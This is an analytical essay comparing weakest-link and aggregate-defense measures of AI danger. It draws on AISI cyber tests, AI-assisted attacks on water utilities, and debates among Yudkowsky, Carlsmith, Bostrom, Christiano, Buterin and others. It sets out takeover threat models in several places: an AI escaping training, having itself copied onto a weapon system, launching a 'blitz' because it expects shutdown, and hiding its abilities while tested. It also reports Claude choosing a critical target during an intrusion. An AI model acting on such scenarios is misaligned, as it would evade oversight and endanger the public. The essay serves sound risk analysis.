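# Weakest-link versus aggregate defense in judging how dangerous an AI system is

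## What an AI's danger is measured against

The danger of an artificial intelligence (AI) system depends on both what it can do and the defenses it faces. Consider a system about as good at breaking into computers as a skilled human professional. It may achieve nothing against a well-run bank that keeps its software current and has staff who watch the network and know how to respond to an intruder. But the same system could interfere with pumps and water pressure at a water utility whose control equipment has gone years without a security update.

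People who assess AI risk disagree about the comparison class, meaning the set of defenders or targets against which they measure an AI's capability. On the weakest-link measure, an AI is dangerous if it can overcome the least-defended critical target, where a critical target is one whose failure could by itself cause or start a catastrophe. On the aggregate measure, an AI is dangerous only if it can overcome civilization's total defensive capacity, which includes governments, companies, hospitals, armies and the AI systems that work for them.

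The two measures give the same result for systems too weak to beat anyone and for an imagined system strong enough to beat everyone. They give different results for modest systems, meaning AIs about as good as skilled human specialists in the relevant field and well short of superintelligence.

### The bank and the water utility in practice

Tests of real models show part of this split. The AI company Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested it on a simulated attack against a corporate network. The attack has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and got through 22 steps on average. AISI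 later tested a newer version of the model, which completed the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts and a simulated attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10.

None of these networks had anyone defending it, and setting off alarms carried no penalty for the model. AISI therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended business networks once it had access to them. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a system with up-to-date protection, monitoring, and people or software ready to respond. It repeated the caveat in May, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. By August two newer models, GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Mythos 5, could nearly complete the corporate simulation, but The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* notes that the simulation still had no active defenders.

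So the verdict "harmless against a bank" rests more on a lack of tests than on a test the AI failed. Banks are also not hardened throughout. DT Next's *AI model: Why banks are worried about Anthropic's latest* explains that a number of US banks received early access to Mythos Preview to find their own flaws, but that the industry still runs on many decades-old systems.

The evidence about the utility's defenses is firmer. *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), a joint warning from the US agencies NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, reports that attackers were using AI-generated scripts against programmable logic controllers, the small computers that run industrial machinery. Owners had left these controllers reachable from the internet, with outdated software or poor protection. Water was among the sectors the attackers targeted most. John Watters, chief executive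 of iCounter, said in SC Media's *Unspecified actors making AI-assisted attacks on critical infrastructure* that a water utility with 900 employees may have one IT person, who looks after everything from email to the controllers in the treatment plant.

Both organizations have an attack surface, the set of points where an attacker can get at a system or a society. The utility's is probably smaller than the bank's, but far less of it is guarded.

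### The line between Before and After

The choice of comparison class would matter less if people could correct every mistake about AI afterwards. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that there is one mistake people could not correct. In a passage Adler quotes in a review of the book, they divide history into two periods. In the first, an AI is too weak to kill everyone and cannot resist attempts to change its goals. In the second, a superintelligence "must never try to kill us, because it would succeed." Engineers can learn from observed failures only in the first period, but those lessons have to hold in the second.

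Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to choosing a dictator. Someone could test whether a co-worker, Bob, would abuse absolute power by making him the mock dictator of a town. The test would show little, because Bob knows the townspeople can still throw him out. Likewise, if an AI has no realistic chance of taking over, its good behavior is weak evidence of what it would do with a real chance.

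This argument needs a line between the two periods. "After" begins when an attempt by the AI would succeed, which depends on the opposition it faces. If bringing down one critical target is enough, "After" could begin with a modest system, but it begins much later if the AI has to defeat everything that civilization can field. Even if the AI stays the same, the capability it needs rises when defenders repair their weak spots and falls when a new one opens.

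Clara Collier bases an objection on this dependence. In a follow-up to a critical review of the book, Collier wrote that taking over the world is "a two-place function", meaning that it depends on both the AI and the world the AI is in. Collier argues that no particular IQ is enough for world domination. Across a wide range of ability, AIs would surpass human experts but still be unable to take over alone, and the outcome would depend on how people respond, with or without AIs of their own. Collier adds that intelligence may not be the bottleneck. Takeover stories often rely on advanced bioengineering, and the biologists Collier consulted doubted that anyone could do it without many slow real-world experiments.

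Collier's review, *More Was Possible*, argues that the book's claim that humanity gets "one shot" assumes a sharp break between today's AIs and a superintelligence. If progress is continuous, even if it is fast, people get more than one shot.

The two objections are not equally strong. It is hard to deny that takeover depends on the world as well as the AI. For any given state of the world's defenses, though, there may still be a level of AI ability at which a takeover would work, and Collier's point is that nobody can find that level by examining the AI alone. It is less clear whether gradual progress gives engineers several shots. Many small failures may teach them a great deal, but none would test an AI that could actually take over. Collier objects to the book's certainty, but would accept that building such an AI carries an unacceptably high chance of killing everyone.

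### Decisive strategic advantage

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave the line a more exact form in 2024. An AI has a decisive strategic advantage if it could kill or disempower all humans by trying to. From that point on, people depend on the AI's motives for their safety, where earlier they could depend on its inability. Carlsmith distinguishes four types:

- Unilateral: one AI agent could take over without the cooperation of any other AI agent.
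- Coordination: a set of AI agents could take over by working together, and they are in a position to work together.
- Short-term correlation: nearly all humans would lose power if a set of AI agents sought power in harmful ways within a short period, even without coordinating.
- Long-term correlation: nearly all humans would lose power if a set of AI agents sought power in harmful ways over a long period, even without coordinating.

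Carlsmith counts copies of a model as one agent if they share a lineage and work toward the same outcome in the world. A million copies of one model, spread over many data centers, could therefore hold a unilateral advantage.

A unilateral advantage is close to what the aggregate measure tests for, since it sets one AI against everyone else, including other AIs. Carlsmith thinks people can and should prevent it by keeping the rest of the world strong enough relative to any single AI. The aggregate measure is harder to apply to the other three types, because an AI that guards a network counts toward civilization's defenses only while it keeps guarding it, and Carlsmith expects that people may have to rely on powerful AIs to hold back other powerful AIs. Timing also matters. If two AIs seize servers six months apart, people have a chance to deal with the first before the second begins, but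 they may not if the seizures are days apart.

Carlsmith adds that the advantage is more a matter of degree. A takeover attempt has some probability of success, and each AI in a series might have better odds than the last, so there may be no single day on which After begins.

### Three outcomes with three thresholds

Arguments about dangerous AI often run together three outcomes of very different size.

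Serious local harm affects a town, a company or a region, and recent attacks on infrastructure are examples. Sabin (2026), in *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack*, reports that hackers changed the water pressure in some American towns and that officials told residents to boil their water as a precaution. A British power plant shut down for four days after a break-in, without affecting the country's wider supply.

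A global catastrophe kills people, perhaps hundreds of millions or more, or destroys institutions across much of the world, but leaves survivors who can rebuild and still govern themselves.

Permanent disempowerment or extinction allows no recovery. This is the outcome that Yudkowsky, Soares and Carlsmith have in mind.

Each outcome can have its own danger threshold, the capability level above which an AI could cause a stated harm if it or its user tried. The thresholds differ because each outcome requires overcoming different opposition. An attacker who wants to cut off a town's water has to get past one utility's defenses. An attacker who wants to start a pandemic has to get past whatever would stop the release and early spread of a pathogen, but does not need to control anything afterwards. An AI that wants to rule permanently would also have to outlast the response of everyone still able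 to fight back. A person can therefore consistently hold that current AIs have passed the threshold for local harm but are far from the threshold for takeover.

One of these outcomes can grow into another. The NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA advisory lists cascading effects across interconnected systems among the possible results of an attack on controllers, and a catastrophe that spared most people could still set off a war. Whether a target is critical depends on whether the damage could spread in this way. A single town's water utility almost certainly does not qualify, however weak its defenses. A flaw in a controller used by plants in many industries is a better candidate, though the attacks so far have come nowhere near a catastrophe.

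### A person using an AI, and an AI with its own aims

In the attacks on American controllers, people chose the targets and AI helped them write the tools. People also set the aim of an intrusion campaign in Mexico in 2025 and 2026, but there the AI did some of the choosing of targets. According to WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems*, unidentified attackers used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models to break into government organizations, including a water utility that serves the Monterrey area. The security company Dragos found that Claude, without instruction, had identified a system connected to the utility's operating equipment as a potentially critical target. The attackers tried to reach that equipment and failed.

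For cases like these, evaluators usually ask about uplift, which is how much an AI improves a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with other available tools. Yudkowsky and Soares worry instead about an AI that pursues its own aims against the wishes of the people who run it. Carlsmith's four types also concern this second case. AISI gave Mythos Preview explicit instructions and network access, so the results show what the model can do for someone who directs it but are not evidence that it would attack anyone unprompted.

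Defenses against a person misusing an AI differ from defenses against an AI acting for itself. A company can train its model to refuse a criminal's request or close the criminal's account, and the police can make an arrest. These measures do little against an AI acting for itself, so developers depend on training its aims, monitoring its actions and limiting what it can reach. A human attacker also has money, hands and a legal identity, which an AI on its own would have to obtain. A modest system may therefore pass a danger threshold with a willing person's help well before it could do so alone.

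### The offense-defense balance

Strategists use the offense-defense balance to describe how much a defender must spend to hold off an attacker who spends a given amount. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, take an example from the political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones. If a state must invest $3 million in its forces to defeat a defender who has invested $1 million, the balance is 3:1, and defense is cheaper than offense.

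Garfinkel and Dafoe make the idea more general. Let *A* be the attacker's investment, *D* the defender's, and *F*(*A*, *D*) the degree of success that the attacker can expect. Choose a level of success that matters, and let *A*\* be the smallest investment with which the attacker reaches it against *D*. The balance is then

*R* = *D* / *A*\*

and a larger *R* means an easier attack. In the example *R* is one third. It need not stay there: if the defender spends $2 million, the attacker may need more or less than $6 million.

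Garfinkel and Dafoe also stress that any such balance depends on the objective, the form of conflict and the actors involved. An AI can therefore shift the balance against water utilities without changing it for banks. Security experts told Sabin that AI has cut the time, cost and expertise hackers need to get into industrial systems, though it has not fundamentally changed how they do it. In the formula, *A*\* falls while the utility's *D*, which is set by its budget, stays the same.

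The weakest-link measure calculates *D* for the least-defended critical target. The aggregate measure calculates it for civilization as a whole, and that total is meaningful only if spending in one place protects another. A bank's spending on its own network does not protect a water plant, but a software company that repairs a flaw for all its customers may protect both.

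## The case for judging by the least-defended target

People usually put the argument for the weakest-link measure in one sentence: defenders have to protect everything, while an attacker needs to succeed only once. Otto Barten and Sammy Martin (2025), in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, call this the "many-to-one" problem. Written out in steps, the argument runs:

1. An attacker can choose which critical target to strike.
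2. At least one critical target is poorly defended.
3. Strong defenses elsewhere do not protect that target.
4. Therefore, the danger threshold is the capability needed to overcome the least-defended critical target.

Suppose five critical targets would take 90, 85, 80, 75 and 30 units of skill to overcome. The threshold is 30, the skill needed to overcome the weakest. Defenders can raise it to 70 by strengthening that target to 70, but strengthening the other four to 100 would leave it at 30. The economist Jack Hirshleifer gave this weakest-link rule its standard form.

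The conclusion follows from the three premises, but each is empirical and could be false. To choose a weak target, an attacker must first learn that it is weak and find a way to reach it. AI may help with the search, as Claude did in the Mexican intrusion.

The argument requires a target that is both critical and poorly defended. Exposed controllers at water utilities show that poorly defended targets exist, but one town's water plant is not critical. A nuclear arsenal is critical, but its owners guard it. Much of the disagreement is over whether any target meets both conditions.

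Strong defenses elsewhere help only if they can reach the weak spot in time. Barten and Martin give a legal reason why they might not. An AI working for a security company may have few lawful options outside its client's servers, and an AI working for the police can act only within its state's territory and only after someone has broken a law. An attacking AI can ignore such limits. Defenders do have some advantages, such as lawful access to money and staff, and cooperation from the authorities.

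Barten and Martin also state the conclusion as a "single domain theorem": if the attacker can win in one domain, and winning there is sufficient for takeover, the whole defense fails. This is close to true by definition, because a win that is sufficient for takeover already means the defense has failed. In their own example, an AI escapes from its training environment, persuades someone to copy it onto a computer connected to a weapon of mass destruction, fires the weapon and threatens to do so again. Defenders could stop it at any of those steps. A target's defense therefore includes every barrier on the way to it, so a target with little protection of its own is still well defended if it is hard to reach.

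### Routes that no defender listed

The strong version of the argument concerns a superintelligence that finds a way to attack that nobody had thought to guard against. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a chapter on this called "We'd Lose", and the book's online *Resources for Chapter 6* describe trying to counter or contain superintelligent AIs as "a dicey affair". The essay *The Problem* sets out the underlying assumption that AI progress will not stop at the human level and that later systems will substantially surpass people in all capacities, including scientific and military ones.

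In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, criticized *AI 2027*, a scenario in which misaligned AIs end up killing nearly everyone. He argued that the scenario's biological attack was far from certain to work, and made similar arguments about hacking and persuasion. Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, answered him in July 2025 in the discussion under Daniel Kokotajlo's *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025). Demski wrote that the method a superintelligence chose would be "probably better than any specific plan we can come up with". If so, showing that each known plan would fail gives little reassurance, because the least-defended target may be one that none of those plans covers.

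No survey of existing defenses could confirm or refute this. Its supporters need to show that such an AI is coming, that unlisted routes exist, and that the AI could find and use one without long trials in the physical world. The biologists Collier consulted doubted the last point. A Lawfare review of the book also treats it as an open question whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

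The strong version also does little to settle which measure is better, since both lead to the same judgment of an AI that could beat everyone. Demski may well be right, but an evaluator cannot test a model against a target that nobody can name.

### Weaknesses that nobody has fixed

The modest version of the argument requires only a modest system, or a person using one, and a weakness that specialists know about but nobody has fixed. *AI and Cheap Weapons*, an essay on the falling price of dangerous AI systems, applies this argument to terrorists and other non-state groups. It argues that even human-level help could be enough for them to acquire weapons of mass destruction, especially biological, chemical and cyber weapons.

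Barten and Martin describe a similar attack by an AI acting for itself, which they call a "blitz". The AI is superhuman at a few things, such as hacking, but only about human-level at long-term planning. It attacks power grids, banks and communications, tries to have known pathogens made, or blackmails people on a large scale, to create chaos in which it might survive and gather resources. It might do this rather than wait for better odds, as a cautious AI would, if it expected its developer to shut it down soon, had a goal short of world control, or overestimated its chances.

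The modest version rests on more ordinary evidence. Researchers can test how well a model does a specialist's work, count exposed systems, and measure how long their owners take to repair them. They can also ask how far the damage from one failure would spread, though this is the hardest part. Yudkowsky is better known for the strong version but offered some support for the modest one in the discussion under Kokotajlo's post. Yudkowsky wrote that even after Covid-19, governments did not shut down gain-of-function research (which gives pathogens new or stronger abilities), let alone pay for fast defenses in advance.

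Proving the strong version would not establish the modest one. A superintelligence might succeed by a route that no human-level system could find or follow, while every weakness a human-level system could exploit leads only to local harm. Similarly, a long list of unrepaired controllers does not show that a superintelligence would find a weakness missing from the list. Anyone who uses what a superintelligence could do to judge a model already on sale still needs evidence about that model and its targets.

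### Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom extended the argument to any technology in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been gray (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

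Bostrom's main example is a thought experiment called "easy nukes". In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed getting useful energy from the atom as "moonshine". Szilard then thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Building a bomb turned out to take several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a metal object between two sheets of glass.

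In this imagined history, Szilard cannot explain the danger to other physicists without spreading the secret. The US government might ban nuclear physics, but students would wonder why, and scientists abroad would discover the method independently. After a few cities were destroyed, governments might outlaw glass and seize batteries, though some people would have hidden theirs. In the outcome Bostrom calls optimistic, people abandon the cities and live without electricity or glass, under constant surveillance. The United States in the story has as much industry and as strong an army as it did in reality, but neither can stop someone with a battery from destroying a city.

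The real history also bears on the strong version of the weakest-link argument. Szilard found a route to atomic energy that a leading expert had ruled out, but building a bomb with it still took the Manhattan Project.

The hypothesis itself is conditional. If technology keeps developing, Bostrom proposes, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation here means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts more than a decade. The default condition has three features:

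- Limited preventive policing. States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes.
- Limited global governance. There is no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- Diverse motivations. Many people and states act out of self-interest, and a few actors, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

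Bostrom does not claim that the hypothesis is true, only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

Easy nukes would make mass destruction possible for individuals and small groups. How easy an attack has to be to threaten civilization depends on how much damage each one does, and Bostrom shows this with two cases in which attacks are harder to carry out. In "moderately easy nukes", five semi-skilled people need a year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons. Most cities would probably survive. In "moderately easy bio-doom", the same team needs a year to make a biological agent that can kill billions when released at a single point. Bostrom expects that civilization would probably last only a few years in this case.

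Only the biological case fits the weakest-link argument exactly. In bio-doom, one successful attack anywhere is enough to bring down civilization. In easy nukes, no single city is a critical target, since the world could lose one and recover. Civilization falls because hundreds of people, who don't need to coordinate, each destroy a city by the same easy method.

An AI with modest abilities could bring either world closer without being a weapon itself. Bostrom warns that a cheaper or more compact way to enrich uranium would remove an important barrier to making bombs. An AI that supplied expertise might do the same wherever a lack of expertise is the barrier.

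### What Bostrom's critics dispute

Much of the published criticism concerns Bostrom's remedy of far stronger preventive policing and global governance. To show what the policing might involve, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and AI watches the recordings for signs of an attack. The system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output.

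In *Existential security*, Tom Hobson and Olaf Corry (2023) object that Bostrom uncritically adopts the logic of national security, and that this leads to surveillance of the whole planet. They fear that a small security elite would act in humanity's name. Maxwell Tabarrok, in *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, also rejects this remedy, calling it a "one-size-fits-all antidote". A commenter there replied that Bostrom discusses the dangers of surveillance at length, and holds that the strength of the case for it depends on how probable his hypothesis is.

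Buterin would rather "armor the sheep" than "hunt down all the wolves", making targets harder to attack instead of watching every possible attacker. Kokotajlo also prefers this where there is a choice, but points out that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because giving everyone body armor is not feasible.

These critics may be right about surveillance, but the world could still be vulnerable. Two other critics address the hypothesis more directly. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is moving the world toward easy nukes. If it isn't, there may be no black ball, or only a very distant one. Bostrom offers no measurement of such a trend, so Hanson's doubt remains unanswered.

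In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković objects to comparing invention to drawing from an urn. He argues that draws are random but new technologies grow out of existing ones, so researchers could map the possible technologies and identify the dangerous ones before anyone develops them. He also thinks that even the easiest kind of mass destruction probably requires some minimum number of people working together, which would make a lone attacker less of a threat.

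Ćirković adds that heavy surveillance could create the attackers it is meant to catch, because totalitarian rule radicalizes people. This "Ye Wenjie effect" is named after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who turns against humanity after Red Guards beat her father to death. Ćirković would therefore try to shrink the apocalyptic residual by opposing totalitarianism and deradicalizing people. But halving the residual helps little if one attacker is enough, and Bostrom had already estimated that it would cut this type of risk by perhaps 5% or 10%, because nobody knows to within several orders of magnitude how many attackers it would take.

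### Humans with ordinary tools

The most serious objection to the weakest-link measure is that it seems to count too much as dangerous. People broke into badly protected systems long before AI could help them, and a modest AI system only matches specialists who already exist. If an AI system is dangerous because it can beat some undefended target, then a competent hacker with a laptop is dangerous in the same sense, and we learn nothing new about AI from the measure.

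Part of the answer is that the measure counts only critical targets, so neither an AI nor a person qualifies by being able to break into a small company's payroll. A harder question is why no specialist has overcome a critical target if a specialist's skill is enough to do so.

Possible explanations are that catastrophes are harder to cause than they seem in theory, that the people who want one lack the skill, or that existing precautions work better than people think. Some groups have had the motive. Bostrom notes that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons and would probably have used them. The failure of these two organized groups suggests that skill and materials have been obstacles.

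The measure therefore needs a baseline. An evaluator has to ask whether an AI puts a critical target within reach of someone who could not reach it before. When a person directs the AI, this is a question about uplift. Defenders of the measure argue that an AI might change several things even if it were no more skilled than a human expert.

**Number of copies.** Holden Karnofsky made this reply in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022). Training an AI takes far more computing power than running it. Karnofsky calculated that the hardware needed to train the first human-level system could then run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That would be more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, and 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population.

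The figures rest on assumptions from that time, including a system that arrives around 2036. They also address the aggregate measure rather than the weakest-link one, because Karnofsky was asking whether AIs could defeat all of humanity combined. Under the weakest-link measure, copies matter mainly because a million of them can search a million possible targets at once. But a criminal with a single account does not control a developer's data centers, and defenders can use copies to search for the same weaknesses. The attacker gains most where defenders also search for weaknesses but nobody acts on what they find.

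An AI that works faster than people leaves less time for help to arrive. Bostrom similarly argues that a new method of mass destruction might spread within hours or days, while a system able to stop its use would take years to build. Speed matters least at the weakest targets, because a slow intruder can enter an unwatched network as easily as a fast one. It matters more when an attacker hits many targets before the first alarm leads to repairs elsewhere, or when a target depends on people who respond quickly. An AI's speed does not make cells grow faster or shipments arrive sooner, so it matters more in computer attacks than in biological ones.

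**Lower cost.** If an attack becomes cheaper, more people can attempt it, and some of them may be willing. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the part of the apocalyptic residual that no punishment would deter. Let *p* be the share of people who are willing and *n* the number who have the means. If willingness is independent of means, the chance that at least one person has both is

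1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* at one in a million, the chance is about 1% when 10,000 people have the means, about 63% when a million do, and above 99.99% when ten million do. This answers the objection better than the number of copies or speed, because it explains how a critical target could survive for decades when skilled people were able to attack it, and still be vulnerable. The calculation is only an illustration, because years of training and work among colleagues may screen out some of the people most likely to attack, and a willing person with the means can still fail. AI also does much more to make knowledge easier to get than it does for laboratory equipment or fissile material, so *n* would hardly change for a bomb that needs kilograms of enriched uranium.

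A plot that needs five specialists can collapse because one of them refuses, loses nerve or goes to the police. Suppose the organizer has to recruit four others, and each has an independent one in ten chance of joining and keeping quiet. The chance that all four do so is one in 10,000. An organizer who could replace all four with an AI would not face those odds, and Ćirković's minimum number of people would fall.

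This reply holds even for a modest AI system, but only if the system is willing to help. A model that refuses, or a company that reports the account, can obstruct the plot as a reluctant accomplice would. That protection is much weaker for an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, because users can retrain it to comply and no company sees their requests. Copies of an AI that pursued its own aims would also not need to persuade one another if they shared those aims. In both cases, the AI can replace people recruited for their knowledge, but the organizer must still recruit someone if the plot requires handling materials or getting into a building.

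## The case for judging by civilization's total capacity

Progress in AI strengthens attackers, but it also strengthens the people and institutions they have to overcome. An AI that could replace a plotter's accomplices could also work for the police, hospital or software company defending against the plot. A powerful future AI will not face today's defenses. Supporters of the aggregate measure therefore want to compare that AI with everyone else at the time it arrives, when they will have AIs of their own.

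### Christiano on the order of events

Paul Christiano's *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) gives an early, compact version of the argument. Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, was answering Eliezer Yudkowsky, who often describes an AI that easily builds nanotechnology (molecular-scale machines) and overpowers humanity after a single failure. Christiano accepts that this would happen if an unaligned, extraordinarily powerful AI appeared by magic, but he thinks it very unlikely in practice. He expects that before any AI can decisively overpower people with nanotechnology, other AIs will either have transformed human research or kill people in "more boring ways".

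Christiano's reason is that developers constantly reward AIs for impressive work, which selects against a system that hides its abilities while it waits. The first AI able to develop nanotechnology will therefore come after others that did something slightly less impressive. Meanwhile, aligned AIs could speed up alignment research and show convincingly how dangerous an unaligned AI would be. They could also use up the "free energy" that an unaligned AI might otherwise have used to grow explosively. Christiano does not say what this includes, but it is presumably things like idle computing power, easy profits and unpatched software.

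Only half of this prediction supports the aggregate measure. If earlier AIs transform research, a later AI will face a much stronger civilization. But earlier AIs might instead kill people in boring ways, before any contest with civilization's full strength and quite possibly through a weakness that specialists already knew about. Christiano's argument is therefore stronger against Yudkowsky's story than against the weakest-link measure.

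Christiano expected governments to respond strongly to a developer that tried to take over the world, but he also saw a good chance that an AI catastrophe would look like an abrupt coup, with little opportunity for resistance. He thought the world would probably become unrecognizable within years, and possibly within months, of feeling a large impact from AI. At that pace, defenders could be far stronger than they are today and still be falling behind.

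### Defenders who stand still

In 2025, Buterin made a similar complaint about *AI 2027*. In that scenario, as Buterin reads it, the leading AI gains godlike economic and destructive powers while everyone else's abilities stay roughly where they were. Yet the same scenario has medicine curing cancer and aging by 2029. Buterin argues that if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories and solar farms by 2030, the second-strongest can install sensors, lamps and air filters in buildings by then, which would make a pandemic much harder to start.

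He concedes that many of his countermeasures would be unrealistic to deploy quickly in the real world of 2025, but replies that *AI 2027* is not set in that world. This is a good reply to a scenario that assumes miraculous technology for only one side, but it does little to address a simpler scenario in which a modest system, or a person using one, attacks before anyone has installed the filters.

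Buterin names three preconditions for his defenses to work:

- Local authorities, whether human or AI, run physical security, and the leading AI does not control them all.
- The leading AI cannot hack the defenses of every other country or city and disable them at once.
- The leading AI does not dominate public information so completely that nobody wants to mount a defense.

All of these concern whether defenders can fail together. A hundred cities that buy their security from one supplier add less to civilization's total capacity than a hundred cities with separate systems. Buterin thinks local control could help or hurt, and warns that governments might lazily depend on a single company. He is more hopeful about hacking and manipulation than most pessimists are, partly because he expects people to have AI assistants loyal to them.

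Defenders can deter an attack even if they could not defeat it outright. Buterin argues that a high probability of even partial failure would discourage an AI that already holds a powerful position from attacking. Carlsmith gives a related reason for keeping the rest of the world strong. An AI that could easily take over by many different methods would not have to worry about the consequences of failure, and if it had scruples about one method, it could choose another. When failure is likely, people's safety depends less on the AI having exactly the right motives.

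However, deterrence only works on attackers with something to lose. It would not stop the people Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", who accept ruin for themselves, or an AI that expects its developer to shut it down soon.

### If one AI pulls ahead

Buterin compares the leading AI's ability to eliminate everyone else to a "knob" that people can turn. He thinks defense is unrealistic in exactly those worlds where one actor gets very far ahead of everyone else. He therefore favors slowing the arrival of superintelligence, but distrusts plans for one well-meaning developer or country to win the race, because nobody else could resist the winner's AI if it turned out to be misaligned.

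Buterin had explained how such a lead could arise in a 2024 interview with the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours. If all AIs grow exponentially at the same rate, the ratio between leader and follower stays constant. If growth is faster than exponential, a small lead widens. Suppose, for illustration, that each AI improves at a rate equal to the square of its capability, and that the leader starts at 1.1 and the follower at 1. The leader is at about 2.4 when the follower reaches 2, and at 110 when the follower reaches 10. In Buterin's worst case, one discovery puts its finder so far ahead so quickly that the others never catch up.

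Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment at OpenAI, likewise sees self-improvement as the only plausible route to a sudden break. Suppose an AI took eight months to train, and each AI then trained its successor in half the time its own training took. The training times would be 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 + … months, so even an endless series of successors would be complete after 16 months. Barak offers this as an optimistic case for rapid growth, and in 2025 he did not think progress was heading that way, because new chips and data centers take time to build. But 16 months is a short time for a water utility to replace its controllers.

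### Many AIs, and abilities that arrive at different times

Barak mainly objects that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* treats takeover as a single event and AI as a single opponent. Takeover would require several capabilities, such as hacking and making biological weapons, and AIs will probably develop them at different stages. AIs would also need a tendency to hide their aims and resist correction. Barak expects that tendency to cause real harm, on a growing scale, well before any AI could take over.

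Each stage of AI progress also gives defenders time. Barak expects AIs to match a top human hacker first, then a leading hacking team, and later the abilities that the strongest states had in 2025. People would be using AI throughout, so a hostile AI would face AI-assisted humans and many AIs from different companies.

The staggered arrival of capabilities is more reassuring for some outcomes than for others. Let *t*₁, …, *t*ₙ be the dates on which AIs acquire each capability. If an outcome requires all of them, the danger begins at the latest date, max(*t*₁, …, *t*ₙ). If any one is enough, it begins at the earliest, min(*t*₁, …, *t*ₙ). Permanent takeover plausibly requires all of them, which favors the aggregate measure. A catastrophe that leaves survivors may require only one, since an engineered pandemic would not need an AI that could also run a government.

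Even so, Barak thinks humanity could have many chances to get AI safety right and waste them all. He also expects societies to rely on AI so deeply that, if all the models suddenly acted maliciously together, they could cause human extinction.

### Defenses downstream of the model

The most developed version of the aggregate view is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They explicitly compare AI with people who have the help of AI, and see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent. Speed is an exception, as in chess, but they think few real tasks depend on it, and people can build narrow automatic tools for those that do, such as controlling a nuclear reactor.

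They also separate capability from power, by which they mean the ability to change one's environment. They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing without limit, but argue that people can prevent the step from capability to power with audits, monitoring, restricted access and systems that shut down safely when something goes wrong.

Narayanan and Kapoor want the main defenses against misuse to be downstream of the model, where an attack would land. Their example is phishing, in which an attacker's email tricks an employee into giving away a password. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no way to distinguish a marketer from a criminal, so training it to refuse will either block honest users or miss dishonest ones. Email filters, browser warnings, secure operating systems and staff training work better. Engineers developed them over decades against human attackers,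 and they work whether a person or an AI wrote the message. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same defenses to help against an AI with its own aims.

They add that AI often helps defenders more than attackers, since a system's owner can use it to find and repair flaws before anyone else does. Google, for instance, added language models to the tools it uses to test open-source software. Limiting powerful AI to a few holders could therefore weaken civilization's total defense. It would also leave many applications relying on the same few models, so one flaw would expose them all, much as computer worms in the 2000s spread across the many computers running Microsoft Windows.

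In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the essay, Narayanan writes of preparation for catastrophic risks, "We have work to do but we're on track." The essay only partly supports this. It explicitly leaves out military AI, a large omission when judging civilization's total capacity, because armies are a substantial part of that capacity and a hostile AI might capture them.

A theory that puts the main defenses near the target must also account for how well each target has equipped itself, because a bank's email filter does not screen a school's mail. Narayanan and Kapoor partly accept this when they recommend measuring the offense-defense balance separately in each domain.

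### Whether strength in one area can make up for weakness in another

The cryptographer Wei Dai raised this difficulty in response to Buterin. According to interviewer Rob Wiblin's summary for 80,000 Hours, Dai expects AI to speed up research in every direction. If even one line of research favors attackers strongly enough, it could cause human extinction or destabilize the world. People would need to be very lucky for every line to favor defenders.

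Buterin answered that domains favoring defenders can compensate for one that favors attackers, so one such domain is not by itself a failure. Cannons made castles obsolete, but it is unclear whether physical warfare as a whole favors attackers more than it did 1,000 years ago.

Strong defenses can compensate for weak ones only if defenders can move strength to where it is needed. The five targets in the earlier example took 360 units of skill in total. If defenders could spread that total evenly, each target would take 72. If they can move none of it, the attacker still needs only the 30 that the weakest target takes. Some defenses can be shared widely, such as a software fix that reaches every customer overnight, but others can't. Wiblin pointed out that engineers can rewrite a faulty program almost at will, but nobody can rewrite the human body to remove a weakness that a pathogen exploits.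 Protection has to come from outside the body, for example from cleaner air.

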